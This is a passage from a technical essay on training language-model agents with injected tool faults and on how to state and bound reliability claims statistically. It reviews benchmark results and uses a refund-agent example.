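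Another model in the benchmark shows a more extreme effect of clean training. It started from the same 3-billion-parameter model but learned by imitating correct calls instead of by trial and error. It solved 59.8% of the unaltered tasks but only about 2% of those with a runtime error. A model trained only to imitate successful first attempts may not have learned what to do after a failed one.

### What a model needs to do to pass

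All six errors affect only the first call, and the scorer gives full marks if the model's next call is correct. A developer could close nearly the whole gap without any training by writing a few lines of code to repeat every failed call once. The test therefore measures whether a model tries again, and is weak evidence of whether it can tell one fault from another.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to more persistent retrying, and their analysis of the failures supports this. Testing each of six errors on 199 tasks gives 1,194 runs per model. The published percentages imply the following counts.

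| What the model did after the error | Clean training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|
| Made the correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Made a wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| Made no call | 380 | 240 |

After randomized training, omitted calls fell from 47.0% to 34.2% of all failures. In one such failure, a bank balance lookup timed out and the clean-trained model asked the user to supply the same access token again. The model with randomized training omitted the call in 140 fewer runs, while correct calls rose by 106 and wrong calls by 34.

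These numbers would look much the same if the model had become more likely to call a tool whatever it had just read. To tell the two explanations apart, the test would need to include some errors after which the model should stop. In Woo and colleagues' study of error placement, the change that made Qwen3-8B retry also made it continue after many unrecoverable errors.

The scores for rejected credentials are especially hard to interpret, because an agent that reasonably reports the problem to the user scores zero. o4-mini made a correct second call in 62.3% of runs after a timeout, 9.5% after rejected credentials and 7.0% after a rate limit. Some of that difference may come from sensible caution.

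Errors that last longer are much harder to recover from. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the timeout on later attempts, up to three times in all, the clean-trained model's recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They don't report the corresponding figure for the randomized version, which would have tested persistence better.

Learning to retry more often would help the refund agent when the order search is briefly unavailable, but not when the refund policy is out of date. It could also lead to double refunds.

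### Holding out misleading metadata

Retrying doesn't help with misleading tool metadata, so holding out that group of faults is a stricter test. A typical task asks for a cost-effective option and offers two similar tools. The wrong one has a name ending in "Budget" but a higher price in its description. To choose correctly, the model has to read the descriptions and ignore the names.

Zhou and colleagues trained two more models for this comparison, one on altered text and extra tools, and the other on those faults plus misleading metadata. Each run used 1,881 distinct examples, repeated to reach the same total, and lasted the same number of training steps. Accuracy on 696 metadata tasks was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on altered text and extra tools, and 30.3% after training on all three faults.

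Training on the other two groups produced a gain of 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8), a little over a third of the 11.5 points gained with direct practice. The transfer looks larger when measured by the robustness gap, which fell by 6.2 points, from 45.0 to 38.8. About 2 of those points come from a drop in accuracy on unaltered tasks, from 63.8% to 61.8%, rather than from better robustness.

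The held-out group is also fairly similar to the practised ones. An extra tool with a duplicate name and a tool with a misleading name both put a tempting wrong choice in the list, and in both cases the tools' details can help the model choose. This is good evidence of transfer between similar faults, but weaker evidence of transfer to a very different one, such as a price in the wrong currency.

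The scoring may also be too strict for some of these tasks. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil and the scorer accepts only a tool with the abbreviated name "cou_info.cap", although the original "country_info.capital" is still in the list and suits the request. No model scored above 22% on either of the two types with abbreviated names.

Training on a fault did not always teach the model to handle it, so developers can't assume that it will. The model trained on six types of extra tools handled them no better than the clean-trained model (49.6% against 49.5%), though its accuracy rose on runtime errors it had never seen. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model's size limits how well it can tell duplicate tools apart.

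### NoisyAgent and a mixture of clean and noisy attempts

In NoisyAgent, Chen, Cai and colleagues trained agents on failing tools. They altered tool responses and made some simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded. They added noise to at most half of the 64 attempts at each task.

NoisyAgent's main change to the learning algorithm is how it compares these attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization normally subtracts the average reward of all attempts at a task from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. NoisyAgent calculates the average and standard deviation separately for the clean and noisy attempts.

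Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 24 of 32 clean attempts and 8 of 32 noisy ones, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the algorithm pools all 64, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success counts as +1 and every failure as −1. With separate groups:

- In the clean group, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a success counts as +0.58 and a failure as −1.73.
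- In the noisy group, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is again 0.43, so a success counts as +1.73 and a failure as −0.58.

A recovery from a fault now counts three times as much as a routine success, and failing under noise carries a smaller penalty than failing an ordinary task.

The schedule described earlier adds more noise as the agent improves. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. GRPO is the standard algorithm just described. NoisyAgent is based on its variant GSPO, so GSPO is the fairest comparison. The averages weight six domains equally.

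| Training | Retail, clean | Retail, noisy | Food delivery, clean | Food delivery, noisy | Average, clean | Average, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 31.1% | 23.0% | 19.5% | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.2% | 27.0% | 23.3% | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| GSPO | 58.6% | 37.7% | 27.3% | 23.8% | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| NoisyAgent | 60.3% | 43.2% | 29.0% | 28.8% | 37.7% | 32.1% |

NoisyAgent beat GSPO by 4.7 points under noise and by 1.8 points without it. Robust policies often do worse in ordinary conditions, but there was no sign of that here. Chen, Cai and colleagues think noise may work like harder problems, which teach the agent to recover from errors and resolve ambiguity.

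The agent seems to have learned something other than persistent retrying. On noisy retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter version made 11.4 tool calls per episode, compared with 13.7 after GSPO and 13.9 before training. It also wrote about twice as much text. With clean tools, all three made about seven calls. Fewer calls save money and time, but they might also mean fewer checks for silent faults. The published results don't separate the kinds of noise.

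The test was not independent of the training. AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues that supplies the noisy tasks, has five categories of tool noise. NoisyAgent's four training categories cover all five, because its "misleading" category includes factual errors. Training also covers three of the five categories of user noise, all but users who change the subject and users who test the limits of the agent's knowledge. Eight of the twelve people who wrote the benchmark paper also wrote the NoisyAgent paper.

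Training and test still differed in both noise and tasks. Another language model wrote the test noise, using instructions that the benchmark's creators had optimized to mislead OpenAI's o3, and the training tasks came from separately generated environments. The results are therefore evidence that an agent can handle new examples of familiar kinds of noise in new tasks, but they don't show whether it can handle unfamiliar kinds.

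### Noise training in a large model

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* contains the largest published comparison of scores with and without noise in training. Meituan trained the 560-billion-parameter model in more than 10,000 simulated environments from over 20 domains.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
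| VitaBench with noise | 6.3% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| τ²-bench | 78.8% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8% | 62.2% | 67.1% |

Noise training added 7.2 points on noisy VitaBench and 4.9 on noisy τ²-bench, again without any loss on clean tasks, so the benefit isn't limited to small models. The noise in both training and testing was based on the same broad analysis of vague users and unreliable tools, so this is another test on familiar kinds of fault. The report doesn't specify how much noise the training contained or whether the team repeated either run.

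Other companies' models scored close to LongCat on the same tests. GPT-5.2 scored 65.0% on noisy τ²-bench, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.8% on noisy VitaBench, slightly ahead of LongCat. Their developers may also have trained them on failing tools, so the comparison can't show how much of LongCat's robustness required this method.

Together, these experiments show how reinforcement learning changes the share of its clean score that an agent keeps when faults occur. Comparing shares is fairer than comparing the gaps between scores with and without faults, because a model that solves few tasks has few points to lose. LongCat solved only 10% of VitaBench at first, so its gap could not have exceeded 10 points.

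| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without faults | Trained with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, runtime errors | 61% | 51% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, six noisy domains | 77% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, six noisy domains | 75% | 76% | 85% |
| LongCat, noisy VitaBench | 63% | 47% | 70% |
| LongCat, noisy τ²-bench | 75% | 71% | 76% |

Ordinary training left the share about the same in the two Qwen3 models and reduced it in the other three cases. Training with perturbations gave the highest share in every row, but it sometimes barely improved on the starting model. A developer who reports a gain from training with perturbations should also test the model as it was before any reinforcement learning, since part of the gain may only undo damage from ordinary training. Only the first row tests errors that training left out.

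### When more noise makes training worse

Chen, Cai and colleagues also removed parts of NoisyAgent to see which ones mattered. They used the 8-billion-parameter model and food delivery tasks.

| Version | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Fixed level of noise instead of a schedule | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| No noise | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.8% | 13.3% |
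| No training | 13.8% | 11.8% |

Putting noise in every attempt removed nearly all the benefit of training. Even on noisy tasks, the resulting agent did worse than one trained without noise. The gradual schedule added only 1.5 points under noise, so keeping some clean attempts mattered far more. This result comes from one domain and one model, but it is a reason not to copy the robot hand's training too closely. OpenAI's team randomized every episode and the policy still learned, though much more slowly. The randomized ToolRL-DR model also did well without any clean examples, but its training examples contained no failed calls and each needed only one response.

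Bono, Madan and colleagues found a related problem in Atari games such as Pac-Man and Pong. In *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2025), they added noise to the rules that determine what happens next in each game. Across 60 variations, they found cases where an agent trained without noise played the noisy game better than an agent trained in it. The title compares this to practising tennis indoors before playing outside in the wind.

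The effect tended to appear when both agents explored mostly the same parts of the game, perhaps because the rules are easier to learn without noise. When noise led an agent to explore different parts, training with noise worked better. If the same holds for software, clean training might be enough for faults that barely change the right course of action, such as a slightly slower search. But an agent that needs to check the refund policy against a second source would need practice with faults, because a fault-free shop would give it no reason to learn that step.

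The Atari agents were small and learned games from scratch, so the result may not carry over to language models, which start with a lot of knowledge about tools. In NoisyAgent and LongCat, by contrast, agents trained with some noise did best on noisy tasks. The Atari result is still a reason to include an agent trained without noise in every comparison, and not to assume that matching the training noise to the test noise is best.

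### PALADIN's unseen failures

PALADIN, the method by Vuddanti and colleagues, trains models to imitate more than 50,000 examples of tool use in which GPT-5 wrote a recovery from an injected failure. When a tool fails at run time, PALADIN also searches a list of over 55 known failures for the most similar one and applies the recovery stored with it. The table shows how often four models recovered from failures on PALADIN's main test.

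| Model | Before training | After training, without the list | After training, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training on recoveries helped all four models, in contrast to the model in AgentRobustBench that imitated only clean calls. Looking up advice added another 15 to 31 points, and for Llama it helped more than training did. Similarly, in Bench2Robust, written recovery notes helped more than reinforcement learning.

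For a held-out test, Vuddanti and colleagues took unused requests and injected errors that weren't on the list. They report strong results, including recovery on unfamiliar tools at 95.2% of the usual level. But of the twelve scores they give for four models on unseen errors, eleven match the main test's scores after rounding. The twelfth, Gemma's task success rate, is 87.4% in one place and 78.4% in the other. These scores aren't separate evidence of generalization, and they don't fit the 4.8% loss implied by the 95.2% figure.

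The design also has problems. An error left out of the list may still appear in the 50,000 training examples. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools in the test and graded the answers, so an agent could score well partly by learning GPT-5's idea of a good recovery. For a truly new fault, the list can only supply advice for the nearest known one. If a payment service starts returning prices in another currency without an error message, the search for a matching failure may never start.

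### New domains

There is little evidence on whether an agent trained to recover from faults in one domain, such as retail, can also do so in another, such as travel booking. Bench2Robust's training on retail tasks helped little in other domains. NoisyAgent's training in generated environments improved performance on retail, airline, telecom, delivery, in-store and travel tasks, but Chen, Cai and colleagues don't say how closely those environments resembled the test domains.

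Research on ordinary performance offers some hints about how to choose training environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning for language-model agents, found that the main predictors of how well an agent will do in other domains were how much information it has to process at each step of training and how much planning the training tasks require. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, transferred better to simulated science experiments than training in a more realistic simulated household.

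The study also tried a simple form of randomization: adding small irrelevant details to what the agent reads without changing the task. This improved performance in other domains, as did letting the model reason step by step during training, even where it made little difference in the original domain. Supervised training beforehand helped the model keep its existing skills but hurt it in domains missing from the supervised data.

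These results are about whether an agent can do a new kind of task at all. For that goal, a developer could conclude that a refund agent should train with cluttered records and long tasks, and that a perfect copy of the shop's website matters less. Nobody has shown that the same two properties predict whether the agent will notice and recover from a fault in a new kind of task.

### How far transfer has been shown

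The evidence gets weaker as the test moves further from the training.

| What is new in the test | Most informative result |
|---|---|
| Wording and tasks, with mostly familiar kinds of fault | NoisyAgent gained 4.7 points over the same algorithm without noise |
| A neighbouring type of perturbation | ToolRL-DR gained 4.2 points over clean training on misleading metadata |
| Errors after a call, when training had none | ToolRL-DR gained 8.9 points over clean training and 4.1 over the original model, on errors that one retry clears |
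| The domain | Bench2Robust's training gained 2.7 points on airline tasks |
| A real service | No published result among these studies |

None of these studies trained an agent without silent faults and then tested it on them. Zhou and colleagues leave stale data, and tools that report success without doing anything, to later versions of their benchmark. These would be better faults to hold out than another error message, because an agent can't handle them just by retrying.

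Robotics is furthest ahead in the last row, because OpenAI used the physical hand as its held-out environment. In the agent studies, a program or a language model produced every fault in the test. A comparable experiment would have an agent trained without faults and an agent trained with them handle similar requests in a working shop, with staff checking the refunds.

The models are also old by the standards of December 2026. Qwen2.5-3B came out in September 2024, the Qwen3 models in April 2025, and LongCat in January 2026. The newest models from other companies in these comparisons date from late 2025. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are much more capable, and nobody has published a comparison of such models trained with and without randomized faults.

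The newest models may need less help with simple errors, but Xu and Wu found that bad advice in an error message can still mislead GPT-6 Astra. Fault training may therefore help these models most with misleading messages and silent faults, which the published training experiments have tested least.

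## Stating what a training run or test covers

Suppose the shop's developers train the refund agent on a list of tool faults, test it on 300 requests with a fault in each, and see no failures. The table separates four easily confused claims they could make about this result, ranging from a modest statement about the test to a promise about faults that nobody has thought of.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
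|---|---|
| The test included every fault on the list | A record that each fault took effect |
| The agent handles faults drawn the way the test draws them | Enough independent episodes and an accurate scorer |
| The agent handles the faults it will meet in the shop | The same, plus realistic faults and data on how often each one occurs in the shop |
| The agent handles faults that nobody has listed | An estimate of how common such faults are, and tests on faults that were new to the developers |

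Without a test, a training run supports only a claim about which faults the training included, because practice on a fault doesn't always teach the agent to handle it. Even that claim needs checking, because Kraishan found that an injected fault doesn't always take effect.

The length of the list is also a poor guide to reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

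Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults to fix from tests meant to estimate how often a system will fail in use. AgentNoiseBench belongs with the fault-finding tests, because Wang and colleagues tuned its noise to do as much damage as possible. AgentRobustBench serves a third purpose, comparing models. Zhou and colleagues put an error on the first call of every runtime-error episode so that all models would meet it at the same point. That makes the comparison fair, but the scores don't measure how often such errors occur in real use.

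### Fault coverage as a probability

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers use "coverage" in a precise sense. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, treat it as a conditional probability, which is the chance that the system handles a fault given that one has occurred. If c(f) is the share of cases of fault f that the system handles, then

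coverage = Σ P(f | a fault has occurred) × c(f), with the sum over all kinds of fault

Coverage therefore depends on the mix of faults as well as the system. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of timeouts and 20% of out-of-date policy pages. If timeouts make up 90% of faults and out-of-date pages the other 10%, its coverage is 87.5%. If the two are equally common, its coverage is 57.5%.

Coverage also depends on the tasks. Suppose the developers inject the old policy page, with its 60-day limit, into 300 requests. Only 30 of these concern an order between 31 and 60 days old, and the agent pays a wrong refund in 15 of them. Its coverage is 95% if the developers count every injected fault, but 50% if they count only those that could affect the result. Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing the faults and the workload at random from those expected in operation, and they distinguish faults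 that are merely present from faults that cause an error. He and colleagues take similar care with silent faults, since only runs in which the evidence arrived in time can show that an agent ignored it.

Arlat and colleagues also define coverage as a function of time, because a fault that the system handles too late may still do harm. An experiment has to end, so a system that would have recovered a minute later counts as a failure. The same applies to an agent that runs out of its allowed tool calls.

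The developers also need to know how often faults occur to calculate a failure rate from coverage. In the earlier example of ten calls, each with a 2% fault rate, 18% of tasks contain a fault. If coverage is 90%, faults cause 1.8% of all tasks to fail. In a shop where only 1% of tasks contain a fault, the same coverage gives a failure rate of 0.1%. Arlat and colleagues combined injection experiments with fault rates in this way to evaluate Delta-4, a fault-tolerant system of networked computers.

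Reporting a separate score for each class of fault lets a developer recalculate coverage when the mix of faults changes, without running the test again. A single overall score doesn't allow this. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, study estimates based on stratified sampling, in which engineers divide the faults into classes and sample each class separately.

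### What 300 episodes without a failure show

The bound for a test without failures follows from a formula that Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use for software in general:

1. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The chance of no failures is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ.
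3. For n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a test without failures would be less than 5% likely.

The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a test of n episodes with no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n. One failure in 300 episodes would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

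This bound applies only to episodes drawn the way the test draws them. It is also easy to weaken without noticing:

- **Repeated tasks.** If the 300 episodes are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent nearly always gets the same result on the same task, the developers have closer to 30 independent results. The bound is then about 10%.
- **Rare faults.** A fault that the test draws 1% of the time appears in about three episodes. Three successes show only that the agent's failure rate on that fault is below 63%.
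- **A poor scorer.** If the scorer overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles to 2%.
- **Repairs during the test.** If the developers fix the agent after a failure, earlier successes belong to a different version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity. The safe course is to start counting again.

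A low failure rate per task can still make a failure likely over many tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks come from a stated distribution of use. At a failure rate of 1% per task, the chance of completing 100 tasks in a row is 37%.

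### From the test to the shop

Developers can still use a test result to put an upper limit on the failure rate in the shop if they know how the two sets of faults differ. Let q(f) be the share of test episodes with fault f, d(f) the share of the shop's faulty episodes with that fault, and r(f) the agent's failure rate on it. For now, assume that r(f) is the same in the test and in the shop.

1. The failure rate in the test is Σ q(f) × r(f).
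2. The failure rate in the shop is Σ d(f) × r(f). Some of this sum comes from faults in the test's support, and the rest from faults that the test can't produce.
3. Let w be the largest value of d(f)/q(f) for any fault in the support. The part of the sum from those faults is then at most w times the failure rate in the test.
4. Let u be the share of the shop's faulty episodes that lie outside the support. In the worst case the agent fails all of them, which adds u.

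failure rate in the shop ≤ w × failure rate in the test + u

With w = 5, u = 3% and a test failure rate of at most 1%, the bound is 5 × 1% + 3% = 8%. The table shows a mix of faults that would produce these numbers.

| Fault | Share of test | Share in shop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts and rate limits | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Missing fields | 34% | 22% | 0.65 |
| Out-of-date policy page | 6% | 30% | 5 |
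| Faults outside the test | 0% | 3% | – |

The failure rate would reach 8% only if every failure in the test came from the policy page and the agent failed on every unlisted fault. If all the test failures were timeouts or rate limits instead, the listed faults would contribute 0.75% and the total would be at most 3.75%. Scoring each kind of fault separately can therefore give a much better estimate than the general bound, if each kind appears often enough in the test.

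Lemma 1, the worst-case guarantee for domain randomization, is the special case in which the policy runs in a single real environment, so d is 1.

Developers control w through the design of the test. If they draw half of the episodes at the frequencies in the shop's logs and the other half evenly from the whole list, no listed fault can be more than twice as common in the logs as in the test, and they still get some practice data on rare faults. Zhao describes a related technique, importance sampling, which tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then reweights the results to correct for the difference.

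The shop's frequencies are estimates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sorts a log of an agent's use into classes and estimates a range for each class's frequency instead of a single value. The method it builds on adds a small number of imaginary cases to the log, counting none of them in the class for the lower end of the range and all of them for the upper end. If 3 of 100 incidents involve an old policy page and the developers add two imaginary incidents, the range is 2.9% to 4.9%. Using the upper end to calculate w is the cautious choice.

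The assumption that r(f) is the same in both places is the hardest to check. It fails if the injected timeout has clearer wording than the real one, or if the real fault mostly affects difficult requests while the test spreads it over all of them. Treating "timeout on a large business account" and "timeout on an ordinary account" as separate faults reduces the second problem, but it makes the list longer and leaves less data on each fault.

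### Estimating the share of unlisted faults

It may seem impossible to estimate how often faults outside the list will occur, but there is a standard method. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimator, after Good and Alan Turing. The developers sort past incidents by kind and count the kinds that occurred exactly once:

estimated chance that the next incident is of a new kind = kinds seen once / total incidents

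If the log contains 1,000 incidents and 40 kinds appear only once, about 4% of the next incidents should be of a kind that isn't in the log. Each of those 40 incidents, and no other, would have been new to someone who had seen the remaining 999. They make up 4% of the log, and the next incident should be new about as often.

u is about 4% if the test covers every kind of incident in the log, and about 6% if it leaves out kinds that account for another 2% of incidents. Kinds with only one or two recorded cases are hard to reproduce well, so developers may also want to know how much of real use falls into them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum.

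The estimate can be wrong by several percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on this error that holds for any distribution of kinds. For 1,000 incidents and 95% confidence, the bound is about 16 percentage points either way, so if the estimate is 4%, the true share could be as high as about 20%. Reducing the bound to 2 points would take about 64,000 incidents. The bound is conservative by design, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

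Software testers already use the method. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program many automatically generated inputs in search of crashes. He compares this to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest, with each path through the code as a species. In one example, the fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-processing library in 12 hours without a crash, and 447 paths occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later it was below 1 in a million. An input that crashed the program would also have counted as a new species, so these figures are upper limits on the chance of a crash.

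Fuzzers adapt to earlier results, which violates the method's assumption that draws are independent. Böhme still found that the estimates he tested had fairly low bias on six programs and improved as the number of inputs grew.

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) discusses two limits that also apply to agents. The estimate covers only failures that the test can recognize and inputs that the test can generate. A phone-app fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery can't reveal crashes that a low battery causes. Similarly, a log that records only error codes allows an estimate of new error codes, but it gives no information about a policy page that silently changes from 30 days to 60.

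### When the log stops being a guide

The Good–Turing estimator assumes that incidents are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. Outages violate the independence assumption because one cause produces many errors. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 incidents came from one afternoon when the order search was down. Counting them as one incident leaves 501 and raises the estimate from 4% to about 8%. The shop should therefore count each outage as one incident.

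The developers also have to agree on what makes two incidents the same kind. If they sort all 1,000 into ten broad classes, probably no class will contain just one incident, and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every incident as unique, the estimate will be 100%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest a more useful rule, which counts a failure as new if none of the fixes for earlier failures would have prevented it. An incident in which a policy page wrongly gives 45 days is then the same kind as one in which it wrongly gives 60, if checking a second source would catch both errors.

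Li and colleagues count new kinds of failure by the agent, not new kinds of tool fault. This is closer to what the shop cares about, because the agent may cope with some faults it has never seen. Li and colleagues also address the common mistake of checking the estimate after every session and stopping as soon as it looks low enough. A developer who does this will tend to stop after a lucky run.

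Their solution resembles a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that at least 4% of sessions still produce a new kind of failure. The gambler gains a little when a session produces no new kind of failure and loses much more when one does. If the claim stays true, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%, so winning that much is good evidence that the share has fallen below 4%. The resulting bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. On a collection of real coding-agent sessions, it was also tighter than an ordinary Good–Turing bound meant for a single check.

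Software updates are a more basic problem. If a payment service switches from percentages to decimals tomorrow, every incident in the log will predate the change. The 4% estimate applies to the old software, and the share of new faults after the update could be as high as 100%.

Developers could treat the updates themselves as the sample. Littlewood and Strigini consider how far to trust a development method that has always produced good software. Starting from no prior knowledge, they put the chance of another success after n successes at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By the same formula, the chance that the next update is harmless after 18 harmless ones is 19 in 20. The estimate assumes that all updates are alike, so a complete rewrite of the payment service would need its own test.

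### How low a failure rate testing can establish

In the early 1990s, researchers on safety-critical software showed that testing alone could not establish the reliability required of some systems. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered a requirement that software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If software just met that requirement, testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

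Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer can infer from a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, there is an even chance that the next failure will come within another period of the same length. A shop whose agent has gone six months without a wrong refund would therefore have an even chance of seeing one in the next six months. The observer needs other evidence, such as experience with very similar systems, to justify more confidence.

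Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. The refund agent may be such a system. The table assumes that each simulated episode costs 20 cents and takes a minute, and that the developers run 100 at a time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes without a failure | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $60 | 3 minutes |
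| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $6,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $600,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $600 million | 57 years |

On these assumptions, testing could establish a rate of 1 in 10,000 quite easily, and cost would become a serious obstacle at around 1 in a million. There is no universal cut-off, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that they never proposed one. They add that faster computers have made much longer tests possible. The question then becomes whether the test software and the scorer are correct. A scorer that mistakes one failure in 1,000 for a success does little harm, but if a flaw hides one kind of failure completely, running millions more episodes will not reveal that kind of failure.

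These figures apply to faults drawn by the test, and the limit appears much sooner for faults in the shop. With w = 5 and u = 3%, extending the test from 300 to 30,000 episodes lowers the bound only from 8% to 3.05%, because more simulated episodes don't reduce the share of unlisted faults. If an agent's tools change often, testing on a fixed list may be unable to establish a failure rate below a few percent of faulty episodes, even though the test is easy to run.

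The alternative is to sample the shop's own requests. If staff check the agent's proposed refunds before any money moves and find no failures in 300 randomly chosen requests with faults, the 1% bound applies to the shop directly, without w or u. At a fault rate of 18%, finding 300 requests with faults would mean sampling about 1,700. Staff would also have to recognize silent faults, and the result would hold only while conditions stayed the same.

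### What trials on a real robot cover

Roboticists have the same difficulty with simulated tests, so they run the policy on the real machine. A trial on OpenAI's robot hand included the tendons, the worn rubber and the screw hole whether or not anyone had listed them. The team could therefore measure how well the policy worked on that hand without estimating how much its simulator had left out.

Such trials are limited by their small number. OpenAI's team ran ten per policy, and even ten successes would show only that the failure rate is below 26%. The trials also cover only one hand, in one laboratory, at one time. When the team reran its 2018 policy after changing the setup, the mean score fell to 4.0, so the earlier result no longer applied.

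Robot engineers can sometimes extend a result beyond the conditions they tested. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can design a physical system for more stress than it will meet in use, and expect it to cope with normal conditions. That argument assumes that behaviour changes gradually with stress, which isn't true of many software faults. For software, Böhme points to methods such as Good–Turing, which require a suitable sample but not gradual change.

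That sample is easier to collect for an agent than for a robot. A shop that handles 1,000 requests a day can gather more real cases in a morning than OpenAI's team could run on its robot hand in the whole experiment, and the agent doesn't wear out. But an outside company can change a tool without telling the shop, while a robot's owner usually knows when someone has replaced a part. A claim about an agent may therefore stop being true without anyone noticing, unless the shop regularly repeats a small test.

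### A template and two examples

Zhao argues that a reliability claim should state the version, the intended use, what counts as a failure and how uncertain the result is. Adapted to tool faults, a defensible claim gives:

1. **The system:** the versions of the model, its instructions, the surrounding software and the tools.
2. **The outcome:** what one episode is, what counts as a failure and who or what judged it.
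3. **The faults:** the list, how often the test drew each one, how long each lasted, and how often each took effect.
4. **The result:** the number of independent episodes, the number of failures and the resulting bound.
5. **The link to real use:** the period of the logs, the largest ratio w, the outside share u, and how the developers estimated them.
6. **The exclusions:** faults that neither the logs nor the scorer would reveal.
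7. **The expiry:** the changes that end the claim, and a date for repeating the test.

The shop could justify this statement:

> In November 2026 the shop tested version 3.2 of its refund agent, with the tool versions then in use, on 300 independently drawn requests. Each request contained one of 75 kinds of tool fault, including every kind in the August to October logs, and each fault took effect, according to the test records. A failure was a wrong refund, a missed refund the agent could have made, or a false statement to the customer. Two staff members checked every case and found no failures. With 95% confidence, the agent fails on less than about 1% of requests drawn this way. No kind of fault is more than five times as common in the logs as in the test, and an estimated 4% of future faults will be of kinds not in the logs. If these estimates are right, the agent fails on at most about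 9% of real requests with a fault. The 9% figure excludes wrong tool responses that nobody has noticed. It applies only until the agent or a tool changes, or until January 31, 2027, whichever comes first.

Of the 9%, 5 points come from the difference between the two mixes of faults and 4 from unlisted kinds of fault. If 18% of requests contain a fault, 9% of faulty requests is at most 1.6% of all requests. If the shop repeated the test with faults drawn at the frequencies in the logs and again saw no failures, the bound would fall to about 5% of faulty requests.

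The same test would not justify this statement:

> The shop trained its refund agent on 75 kinds of tool failure, and the agent passed all 300 tests. It is therefore more than 99% reliable in production, even when tools fail in ways nobody has seen before.

The number of kinds of fault in training is not evidence that the agent can handle them. The 99% figure is correct for the test, but the statement applies it to production and omits that faults occur there at different frequencies and that some aren't on the list. It also lacks a definition of failure, a version and an end date for the claim.

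The test doesn't support the promise about failures nobody has seen, because every fault in it came from the list. Success on held-out errors would add a little support, but developers choose those errors themselves, and a retry clears most of the published examples. For better evidence, the shop could freeze the agent, wait for new kinds of fault to appear in its logs, and test the agent on each kind before adding that kind to the list. If the agent handled 30 new kinds without a failure, its failure rate on new kinds would probably be below 10%, as long as later ones resembled those 30.
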